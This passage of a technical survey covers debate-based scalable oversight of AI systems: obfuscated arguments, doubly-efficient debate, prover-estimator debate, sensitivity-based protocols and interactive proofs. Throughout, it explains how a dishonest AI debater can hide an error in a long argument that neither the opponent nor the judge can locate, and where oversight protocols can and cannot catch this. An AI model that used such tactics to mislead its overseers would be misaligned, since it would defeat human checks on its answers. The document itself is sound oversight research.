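Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the other debater can do no better than guess at random which one it is.

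Barnes and Christiano believed such arguments were possible for every physics question they were studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early splits, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and the only easy way to find it was to read every step. They gave no figures for how often the tactic succeeded. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors, Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically.

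Later researchers have still taken the problem seriously. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes it as the main way debate could fail to give the answer that a full examination of the argument would give.

### A number nobody can factor

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, and nobody has published its factors. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding a factor, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 has factors other than 1 and itself. Suppose Alice has to argue that it has none. She picks a number X and makes two claims:

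1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Bob knows that at least one claim is false. For the example to work, the claims should cover only numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048. That range contains the smaller prime factor but not the larger one, so exactly one claim is false. If the claims covered the whole range, Bob could always pick a false one without factoring anything, because he knows that there is a prime factor on each side of the square root.

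Alice chooses X so that both debaters think the smaller prime is equally likely to be on either side. If Bob had a reliable way to pick the false claim, he could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range that contains the prime. The smaller prime can't exceed the number's square root, which is about 2¹⁰²⁴, so around 1,024 correct choices would leave only the prime. Alice doesn't know the factors, but she doesn't need them to state her two claims.

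Bob argues that a primality test shows RSA-2048 to be composite. He supports this with a lemma and a proof that the test always identifies composite numbers correctly if the lemma is true. Alice can copy his objection and say that one of his steps must be wrong, although she doesn't know which.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat a real debate. The two arguments look very different, and Bob might convince the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then support his proof, while his failure to find a factor would be no evidence for her claim. But the physics arguments did not differ so obviously, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

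### Why a sound argument looks almost the same

A correct argument about physics can also be long, and a single error might ruin its conclusion. Whether the argument is sound or obfuscated, one debater says that it is very probably free of errors, and the other says that it probably contains one somewhere. Any step the judge examines will be correct in the sound argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

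If one of an argument's 1,024 steps contains an error, a judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. If the claim started with a 50% chance of being true, finding no error in that step raises the probability to only 50.02%. To reach 99%, the judge would have to check 1,014 different steps. These figures assume that the judge never makes a mistake. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments. Less than half of each argument took about 30 steps, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a final step to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably too much to ask.

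They considered whether a judge could detect an obfuscated argument by checking if its reasons match the ones that led its author to the conclusion. But an honest expert often has to present different reasons too, because an intuition developed over years of practice means nothing to a judge without that experience. A reader suggested that Bob should start a debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that Bob's reasons might again be hard to justify. For example, a physicist may have only a feeling, based on many earlier problems, that an approach will get messy.

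### The limit to MA

The theorems about PSPACE and NEXP had suggested that debate could settle questions whose full arguments are exponentially long, because the debaters would know which path to follow through them. Barnes and Christiano concluded that this was too optimistic. They wrote that if the debaters can compute only for polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

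MA stands for Merlin–Arthur, after a powerful but untrustworthy wizard who tries to convince a king. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if a polynomial-time verifier that can toss coins can check polynomial-length proofs that the answer is yes. When the answer is yes, some proof must make the verifier accept with probability above 2/3. When the answer is no, every proof must leave that probability below 1/3. Without the coin tosses and the errors they allow, this would be the definition of NP.

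The limit arises because debaters with polynomial time can only write and check arguments of polynomial length. If Bob cannot be relied on to find the flaw in a huge argument by following one path through it, someone has to go through the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano made an exception for arguments that are correct unless many of their steps are wrong, since random checks would find one of those errors.

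This limit excludes many expert judgments as well as exotic mathematics. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they can't write out an argument whose every step a layperson could verify. The same may often be true of an AI model that has learned from huge amounts of data.

Another reader suggested that each debater first write out a complete argument in terms the judge can understand, so that the opponent can quote any unsupported passage. Barnes replied that this is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but that it works only if the argument is short enough to write down.

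### Doubly-efficient debate

Three years later, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved what debates of roughly this kind can achieve. Their definition of a debate protocol has five parameters:

- The prover time is the computing time that an honest debater needs on either side.
- The verifier time is the computing time that the verifier needs.
- The number of queries, q, is how often the verifier consults the oracle for human judgment.
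- The completeness, c, is the smallest probability with which an honest Alice wins when the answer is yes.
- The soundness, s, is the largest probability with which a dishonest Alice wins against an honest Bob when the answer is no.

As before, c must be above one half and s below it, whatever the dishonest debater does. A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs far less time and makes few queries, ideally a constant number.

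The simplest protocol is for questions on which human judgment never varies. The debaters agree on a set of instructions that takes T steps to carry out, some of which require a person's judgment. As in the debate over a circuit's gates, Alice writes out every step, including her predictions of what people would say. The verifier checks only the step that Bob disputes and asks a person at most once. An honest debater needs time of order T log T, slightly more than carrying out the instructions takes. The verifier doesn't have to read the rest of the transcript because the protocol allows cross-examination.

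As in a dispute game, Alice cannot hide an error, because Bob can carry out the same instructions. If the instructions are a fast primality test, Alice has to write out the steps of running it on RSA-2048. To reach the wrong result, she must falsify a step, and Bob can find that step without factoring the number.

### When people disagree

Real people often disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of an AI system that reviews research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It is told to search for studies, exclude any with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse those. Some readers will see a clear flaw where others don't, so the researchers use a stochastic oracle, which answers each question yes with some fixed probability, as though it asked a randomly chosen person each time.

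Alice now claims that the instructions lead to "yes" with probability at least 2/3. The debate goes through them one bit at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on. For a question of judgment, this is her prediction of how many people would say yes.
2. Separate copies of Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the sum is 1 or more.
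3. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob can abort the debate at this point, and should do so if Alice's probability is wrong.
5. If Bob aborts, the verifier samples the disputed bit many times, asking people if it depends on their judgment. Alice loses if her probability is too far from the observed frequency, and wins if it is close enough.
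6. If Bob never aborts, the last bit decides the debate.

For example, Alice might predict that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If the random numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, their sum is 1.43, which becomes 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed and the review leaves it out. If Bob thinks far fewer people would see a flaw, he can abort and have the verifier ask people whether they see one.

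The random numbers come from both sides so that neither can control the outcome. If one number is truly random and independent of the other, the result is random too. If Alice could choose the result alone, she could state every probability correctly and still get the answer she wanted to every close question.

### How many people would the verifier have to ask?

Alice can still shift each probability by an amount too small for Bob to detect. Over T steps, shifts of around 1/T could add up to a large change in the final answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the instructions to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the oracle's probabilities change, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than K times the largest of those changes.

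The 2024 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues compares two statistics from a survey. The first is the expected share of yes answers, which changes by at most one percentage point if each person's probability of saying yes changes by one point. The second is whether the number of yes answers is odd. If 100 people each have a 1% chance of giving the wrong answer, this result is wrong about 43% of the time. The researchers consider such a statistic almost meaningless, because a single mistaken answer reverses it.

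The protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up to a whole number. If Bob aborts, the verifier takes

r = 192 × d² × ln 100

samples, and Alice loses if her probability is off by at least 1/(4d). When K = 1, d is 150, the allowed difference is just under 1/600, and

r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The verifier might therefore have to ask a single disputed question 19.9 million times. This number is constant in that it doesn't grow with the length of the instructions, but it grows with the square of K, so K = 2 would require almost 80 million answers. The original constants keep the proof simple but are larger than necessary. Even so, the proof requires the observed frequency to be within 1/1,200 of the true probability 98% of the time. By the usual normal approximation, this takes about 1.9 million answers when opinion is evenly divided.

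The theorem guarantees completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. If Alice's probabilities are all within 1/d of the truth, the Lipschitz condition limits the total effect of her errors on the final probability to K/d, which is at most 1/150. The rest of the margin covers sampling errors by the debaters and the verifier. At these rates, a majority vote would need about 130 independent debates to reach the right verdict with 99% probability.

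Irving checked the main theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the checked version covers the protocol's correctness and the number of oracle queries, but not other computing time or memory. In the discussion *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), Irving called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step".

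### What the protocol covers

The instructions do not have to be given in advance. Alice can propose a plan and justify it, and the debaters can then argue over whether the plan passes an agreed check. The theorems cover problems in NP and MA whose verifier may consult human judgment. The savings are substantial only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. Doubly-efficient debate therefore reduces the judge's work but stays within the limit that Barnes and Christiano described.

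In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate the extra work that doubly-efficient debate requires with the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. In a debate that goes into detail only where there is a dispute, a reviewer could claim that one function returns the wrong value. The two sides would trace the dispute to a call to a software library, and then to which version of the library is installed, which a person could check quickly. In doubly-efficient debate, the AI system must instead document how and why every piece of the code works before the reviewer objects to anything.

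The protocol does not help if the complete argument is too long for the debaters to produce. It also requires them to predict human judgment very accurately on any question that might arise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could tolerate wrong answers from people on a limited set of questions.

### Separating human judgment from machine intuition

A model may reach an answer in a few steps that people cannot check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) represents this with two oracles, one for human judgment and one for the rules of thumb that the debaters have learned. Each can answer yes, no or "don't know". The machine oracle can answer every question the human oracle can, and may answer more. A program can replace any question to the machine oracle with a longer series of steps that people can judge.

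Suppose the model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000. Doubly-efficient debate would require the complete explanation, which has a million steps. In a possible shortcut, Alice would write out only the 1,000 machine steps, Bob would choose one, and Alice would explain it. An honest debater would then work through about 2,000 steps instead of a million.

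This fails if the machine oracle answers "don't know" to the questions in Alice's argument. She can fill in the answers herself so that exactly one is wrong, and neither she nor Bob will know which. Bob may then have to work through the full explanation of all 1,000 steps, so he no longer saves any work. In the factoring example, Alice divides the possible factors into many intervals and claims that none of them contains a prime factor. At most two of these claims are false, but the machine oracle cannot identify them.

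Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. He could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain the factors. Because he knows the factors, he can expose a wrong answer. This works only if Bob can create problems with known answers and Alice cannot tell them from the real one.

For some problems, Bob cannot prepare a solved example. For instance, the task might be to find a number that, combined with a given text, produces a fixed hash. With a good hash function, even one such pair of text and number is hard to find. If the required hash can vary from problem to problem, Bob can prepare an example by picking the text and number first and computing the hash from them.

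A reader also asked why the fresh copy of Alice couldn't answer "I don't know". One reply was that not knowing would count against her only if Bob's problem was about as hard as the original, and that nobody had yet found a useful way to state this condition formally.

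## Which arguments can two limited debaters get judged correctly?

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because the rules require him to point to an error he can't find. In June 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, in which Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice, the prover, then has to find a mistake in his estimates.

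### How prover-estimator debate works

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability gives yes or no, and Alice receives a small opening reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims. Bob gives each one a probability, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
3. Random draws with Bob's probabilities make each sub-claim true or false, and an agreed rule combines the results into a verdict on the claim. Alice has said whether Bob's earlier estimate for the claim was too high, too low or about right. She gains if the verdict differs from that estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
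4. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate continues on it.
5. In the last round a person judges the remaining sub-claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from that judgment, and in which direction.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The stakes rise from round to round, so the last round, with the human judgment, counts the most.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into 100 sub-claims that would all have to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing. Saying that 99% is too high doesn't help her either. Alice can't exploit Bob's ignorance unless she finds the false sub-claim herself.

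Bob's estimates must also be consistent with each other. He knows the claim is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. If he treated the sub-claims as independent, the chance that all 100 hold would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, and Alice could exploit the inconsistency. He therefore gives the first sub-claim a probability of 99/100, the second 98/99 if the first is true, and so on. If the first 99 are true, he gives the last one 0. Every draw then contains exactly one false sub-claim.

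### Why the argument has to be stable

Now suppose all 100 sub-claims are true and Bob is the liar. He denies the claim and gives the same estimates as before. Alice can show that any one estimate is too low, but only by 0.01.

For example, a debate with a single split might have an opening reward of 1/16 (0.0625), a stake of 1/4 on the consistency check and a stake of 1 on the final judgment. Alice collects the opening reward if Bob is honest. If Bob lies, he denies her that reward and loses only 0.01, so lying is worth it for him.

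An argument that rests on many pieces of evidence does better. Suppose the claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 of them do. To deny the claim consistently, Bob has to pretend that at least 17 of the 66 do not support it, leaving 49. Even if he spreads the lie evenly, he gives each of the 66 papers a 49/66, or 74%, probability of supporting the claim. Alice picks one, the judge confirms that it supports the claim, and she gains 0.26. If Bob denies the claim but gives honest estimates for the papers, she gains 1/4 from the consistency check instead. Either way, he loses much more than the 0.0625 he would have lost by telling the truth.

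These arguments differ in stability. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the estimates for the sub-claims can shift the verdict on the claim by at most ρ × ε. Here ρ is 100 for the argument whose steps must all hold and about 3.9 for the vote among papers. If Alice always follows Bob's largest error, that error shrinks by a factor of at most ρ at each level. The stakes grow by the same factor, so Bob can't reduce the penalty for a lie by splitting it into many small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adopted this definition in a corrected version in July 2026, after finding an error in the main theorem of their first preprint.

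### What the theorems guarantee

The completeness theorem guarantees an honest Alice an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if she has a ρ-stable argument with d levels and can answer every sub-claim in it correctly. This holds however much computing power Bob has. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the bound is 1/256.

The soundness theorem holds for any strategy that Alice might use. There is always a Bob, built from a limited number of calls to Alice's own strategy, who keeps her average payoff to at most

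p/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. This theorem does not require stable arguments. If Alice's honest argument is unstable, she may be unable to earn the reward for a correct answer, but she still gains almost nothing by giving a wrong one.

To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. If some short calculation that consults Alice can, on average, distinguish his estimates from the truth, they use it to correct the estimates. After a limited number of corrections, no such calculation works any more. Alice then has no profitable bets left, because any such bet could be used to correct the estimates again.

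Nobody can carry out this construction in practice, because each correction compares Bob's estimates with the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him. In its research agenda on complexity theory, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, says it suspects the exponential time is unavoidable and asks for a proof or a counterexample. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play the two roles. Neither player improved reliably, but Guan and Hou do not consider this a refutation of the theory.

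Bob can also be very large. The bound on his size contains a factor of at least 2^(2q), where q is the number of sub-claims. For 99 papers this is about 4 × 10⁵⁹, so the theorem is useful only when each split produces a few sub-claims.

The guarantee applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply. Suppose that Alice lacks a stable argument for at most 1% of questions, that she can't answer some of the sub-claims for at most another 1%, and that the remaining margins are equally small. Then at any such equilibrium she answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly. Her average payoff can also be used to check whether training has worked, because it falls below a known threshold if she often answers wrongly against a well-trained Bob. Neither the guarantee nor the payoff check establishes that her answer to a particular question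 is right.

Bob must also have access to whatever Alice knows. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theory assumes both use the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### Do honest arguments have this form?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) write in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that their work does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice, but they do give a way to produce some. If enough independent pieces of evidence support each judgment in an argument, Alice can replace each judgment with a majority vote over its evidence. John von Neumann used the same idea in the 1950s to design reliable machines from unreliable parts.

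The protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent. Ten studies may all agree because they rely on the same faulty data set, and asking the judge about each one separately won't reveal this. When the pieces of evidence share an error, stability matters for more than usefulness, because the majority vote can give a different answer from the original argument and the debate may reward Alice for defending that answer.

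Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of the obfuscated arguments problem. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she pointed out that stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof whose steps must all be correct. She also wrote that the protocol does not solve her original examples, where the problem was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. She had never doubted that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. But she acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics, and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

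Jacob Pfau suggested a test case in the same discussion. Two debaters have read a textbook proof, the judge has not, and the question is whether the textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence of naturalness would look like.

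Even an argument with plenty of evidence usually depends on a fragile step. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of someone who interprets a vague question and then collects evidence on it. If the interpretation is wrong, all the evidence may be irrelevant. The theorems assume that such steps are known to everyone, which the institute calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

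### Letting Bob object to a fragile argument

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. Bob no longer estimates anything. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. Her answers must imply the claim under a rule everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote. Bob then either shows that the verdict is too sensitive to errors in her answers, in which case she loses at once, or picks a sub-claim to debate next. After d levels a person judges the last sub-claim.

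Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when in fact fewer than half do. At least a sixth of all the papers must then be ones she has misreported as supporting it. If Bob picks at random among the papers she listed as supporting the claim, he finds a misreported one with probability at least

(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

He can do this without having read any of the papers.

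If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could change the majority, and Bob's random pick might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Under the new rules, he can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses even if exactly 50 papers do support the claim. The protocol therefore cannot confirm a truth that rests on such a narrow majority. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because people should distrust an argument that depends on fuzzy judgments and fails if one of them is wrong.

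### Fractional block sensitivity

Bob decides whether an argument is too sensitive by computing its fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many bits an algorithm must read. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would change the verdict. When she lists 66 of 99 papers as supporting the claim, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block.

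Give each sensitive block B a weight w(B) of at least 0, so that for every sub-claim the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this allows:

ρ = max Σ w(B).

If the weights had to be 0 or 1, this would count how many sensitive blocks fit without overlapping. Three blocks of 17 fit into 66 papers, with 15 left over. With fractional weights, the blocks can share papers, which raises the total to 66/17, or about 3.9. If Alice lists only 50 papers, each one is a sensitive block by itself, and ρ is 50.

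*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes an equivalent definition of ρ as a fractional hitting number. Each sub-claim i gets a weight t(i) of at least 0, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is ρ. For the 66 papers, a weight of 1/17 each is enough to meet this condition.

Bob uses these second weights to choose a sub-claim, picking each with probability t(i) divided by the total weight, ρ. If Alice's verdict is wrong, correcting all her false answers would reverse it, so her false answers form a sensitive block. That block has a weight of at least 1, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The weights can be unequal if some sub-claims matter more than others.

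The connection with prover-estimator debate also follows from the first definition. If Bob may misstate each sub-claim's probability by at most ε, the most he can shift the verdict is ε times the fractional block sensitivity. An argument is therefore ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

### How much work this saves

If Alice splits every claim into 99 sub-claims and the debate goes three levels deep, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. If ρ is at most 4 at every level, a single debate follows Alice's false answers down to a leaf with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. How much checking a debate avoids depends heavily on the kind of argument Alice makes.

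| Alice's argument at every level | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|
| A majority is enough, and she claims 66 of 99 | at most 4 | at most 64 |
| A majority is enough, and she claims 50 of 99 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 970,299 |

In the first case, 293 debates give Bob a 99% chance of exposing a false claim, and each debate requires one human judgment about a leaf. Repetition works because Bob chooses at random each time, so Alice can't hide a flaw where he will always overlook it, as she could against copies of a model with the same blind spot.

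An honest Alice has to answer 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, or 297 in each debate. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment in total, but the debaters would have to work through the whole argument, which has 970,299 leaves.

These figures assume that people never misjudge a leaf. If they got 1% of the leaves wrong at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 293 debates about 95% of the time. A person also has to confirm that each split is valid. Otherwise, Alice could choose 99 papers that support her claim, present them as the whole literature, and defend a false claim while reporting on each paper truthfully.

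### A guarantee for each question

The soundness theorem for prover-estimator debate shows that, for each strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that beats hers on average over many questions, but his strategy may depend on hers. The protocol of Li and colleagues gives Bob one strategy that works against every Alice. If her answer is wrong, he exposes it with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each debate. If it is right and she has a suitable argument, she wins every debate by telling the truth, whatever Bob does. Honest play is then a dominant strategy, meaning that neither player needs to know what the other will do. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

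Bob only has to understand how the verdict depends on the sub-claims, not whether they are true. In the PSPACE theorem, he had to know which of Alice's statements was false. For a majority vote, an ordinary program could calculate the weights and make the random choices, so a sceptic would not have to trust the system playing Bob. The calculation may be slow for more complicated rules, because the number of sensitive blocks can grow exponentially with the number of sub-claims. Chen and colleagues use a related condition, robustness to a small share of wrong answers, in proofs with a single prover.

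### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of human judgments needed. They combine the judge and an honest Bob into a single checker, who sees Alice's entire argument and can choose each question based on earlier answers. Suppose the argument has d levels, a sensitivity of at least ρ at every split, and a different question at every leaf. Then for any checker who asks m questions, another possible set of human judgments reverses the verdict on the main claim but changes the checker's chance of accepting the claim by at most m/ρᵈ.

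The proof identifies a sensitive block that the checker rarely examines. If all 99 sub-claims must be true and the checker examines only ten, at least one sub-claim has at most a 10/99 chance of being examined. Making that sub-claim false reverses the verdict, and the checker will probably not detect the change. When the argument has several levels, the same reasoning applies within each part, so the factors of ρ multiply. Li and colleagues note that the same growth follows from *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013).

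To be right with probability 1 − ε in both cases, a checker therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human judgments. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and 99% reliability, the minimum is 63, and the protocol uses 293. The bound holds for each individual argument, not just the hardest ones, though Alice may have a different argument for the same claim that is easier to check.

The bound depends on treating human judgment as a black box. The checker can learn a person's verdict on a leaf only by asking, and can't infer it from verdicts on other leaves. But real judgments are often related. Someone who rejects a statistical method in one paper will probably reject it in the next, so one answer could settle many leaves. If the question is the same at every leaf, a single judgment is enough, which is why the theorem requires the questions to differ.

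In classical proof systems, verifiers can do far better by using the formula or program behind a claim instead of only querying it. Li and colleagues doubt that this will work for human judgment, because someone would have to "read the code" that produces it. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about how people judge would help, or whether a protocol could make more use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Barnes hopes for something similar. When two mathematicians debate a proof that a number is composite, they may be able to tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is true, so they would know where to look for a flaw. One false lemma would still invalidate the proof, and neither protocol gives an honest Alice credit for Bob's ability to find such an error.

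## Can an answer be certified if no AI system involved is honest?

When a debate depends on a majority vote, an ordinary program can play Bob in the protocol of Li and colleagues. Alice is then the only AI system involved, and nobody has to assume she is honest. Complexity theorists have studied this arrangement since the 1980s. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024), which develops part of the theory in the proof assistant Isabelle, credits Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff with introducing interactive proofs. In such a proof, a prover with unlimited computing power makes a claim, and a verifier limited to polynomial time questions her, tosses coins, and accepts or rejects the claim.

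A dishonest Alice can leave a true answer uncertified by refusing to prove it, but soundness still limits her chance of getting a false answer accepted.

### Catching a lie with random numbers

Suppose Alice says how many of the eight assignments satisfy the earlier formula, (p or q) and (not p or r) and (not q or not r). The right number is two. A verifier could count them for this formula, but not for one with 200 variables.

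The first step turns the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The whole formula becomes

g(p, q, r) = (p + q − pq)(1 − p + pr)(1 − qr).

This equals 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other, so the number of satisfying assignments is the sum of g over all eight assignments. But g can also be evaluated at numbers that aren't truth values, such as p = 5, and the proof depends on these evaluations. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 matters.

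Suppose Alice claims that three assignments satisfy the formula. One round of the sum-check protocol goes like this:

1. Alice adds up g over the four combinations of q and r, leaves p as a variable, and sends the resulting polynomial. The true one is s(p) = 1 + p − p².
2. The verifier adds the polynomial's values at p = 0 and p = 1, which must give the claimed total. The true polynomial gives 1 + 1 = 2, so Alice can't send it. She might send t(p) = 1 + 2p − p² instead, which gives 1 + 2 = 3.
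3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and fixes p at that value. Alice must now defend the claim that the remaining sum is t(5), which is 87. The true value is s(5), which is 82.

Alice must still defend a false claim, now with one fewer variable. She had to choose her polynomial before she knew the random number. Two different polynomials of degree 2 or less agree at no more than two points, so at most 2 of the 101 possible numbers could have made her new claim true. After similar rounds for q and r, no variables are left, and the verifier computes g at the three random numbers itself. Her lie goes undetected through all three rounds with probability at most 6/101, about 6%. A much larger prime makes this chance negligible even for hundreds of variables.

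Adi Shamir extended the method to formulas with "for every" and "there is". "For every" becomes a product, "there is" becomes the expression for "or", and extra steps stop the degrees from growing. His theorem, which the survey *State of the Art Report* (2023) dates to 1992, states that interactive proofs settle exactly the problems in PSPACE (IP = PSPACE). A verifier can therefore settle the same problems with one prover who may be lying as with two debaters who play optimally.

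The honest prover in Shamir's theorem may need exponential time. Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum later found a version for ordinary computations in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time. If many steps of the computation can run in parallel, the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

### Models that prove their own answers

In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed training "self-proving models", which give an answer and then prove it to a verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that their verifier is hand-written and fixed, while other researchers train the verifier too.

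For example, a model might answer that the greatest common divisor of 221 and 169 is 13, and add the numbers −3 and 4. The verifier checks that 13 divides both numbers and that

221 × (−3) + 169 × 4 = 13.

Any number that divides both 221 and 169 must also divide −3 × 221 + 4 × 169, which equals 13, so no common divisor is larger than 13. This proof holds regardless of how the model found −3 and 4.

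Soundness here depends only on the verifier, so it holds for every question and every prover, including a badly trained model. Training affects how often the model can prove a right answer, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that the self-proving guarantee about this is only an average over a distribution of inputs. Soundness on every question is much better for a user than high average accuracy, because a user can't tell which answers are wrong from a model that is right 99% of the time, but gets no proof when a self-proving model fails.

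The method works only for questions that already have a proof system, such as finding a greatest common divisor. It can't be used to check whether a contract clause is fair, because no such system exists for that question.

### Why human judgment breaks the proof

At the end of the sum-check protocol, the verifier has to evaluate the formula at random numbers. Suppose part of the formula is a person's judgment of one clause in a four-clause contract, and the values of p and q select the clause. The judgment, O(p, q), is 1 for fair and 0 for unfair. If the random numbers are p = 5 and q = 7, they don't correspond to any clause, so the person has nothing to judge.

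Mathematicians can still extend O to these values. The simplest polynomial that matches all four judgments has the value

24 × O(0,0) − 28 × O(0,1) − 30 × O(1,0) + 35 × O(1,1)

at that point. To compute it, the verifier needs a person's judgment of every clause. If 20 variables select one of about a million clauses, it needs about a million judgments, which is the work the proof was supposed to save. Alice could state the value, but the verifier would have no cheap way to check it.

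A result relativises if it still holds when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The debate theorem for PSPACE relativises because the debaters only choose true or false, which leaves the judge with an ordinary question that a person can answer. Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, does not relativise. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1994 paper by Richard Chang and six co-authors for this, and adds that the theorem still holds if the verifier can also query a suitable polynomial extension of the oracle, but nobody can query a person that way.

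The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team concludes that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, and Chen and colleagues start from this position. The argument is that we can ask people questions but can't write their judgment down as a formula. This requirement is a rule of thumb, partly because it doesn't define exactly what counts as a non-relativising result. Someone may also find a useful method that breaks it, which would be welcome because such methods are often more powerful. The requirement doesn't apply where a program can do the verifier's whole job, as with self-proving models.

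Relativising to an oracle for human judgment is not enough either, because that oracle does not account for the limits of the AI system. Brown-Cohen and Irving added a second oracle for those limits.

### What no single prover can do

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that, in the random oracle model (ROM), no proof system of this kind can cover every computation that consults the oracle while requiring much less work than the computation itself. The oracle's answers are random but never change. The result holds even if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds, and even if the prover's computing power is limited.

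Chen and colleagues explain the result by considering computations whose output depends on every answer. Suppose a computation uses the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yes answers is odd. Alice can reverse the output by misreporting one answer, and the verifier has to check 990 answers to be 99% sure of finding the false one. In a debate, an honest Bob would point out the false answer, and the verifier would only have to check that one.

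### Spot checks for robust computations

Chen and colleagues get round the impossibility by restricting the computations. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If a 5%-robust computation has the output "no" and Alice claims "yes", more than 5% of the answers behind her claim must be false. A verifier who checks 90 of them at random misses every false one with probability below

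0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.0099,

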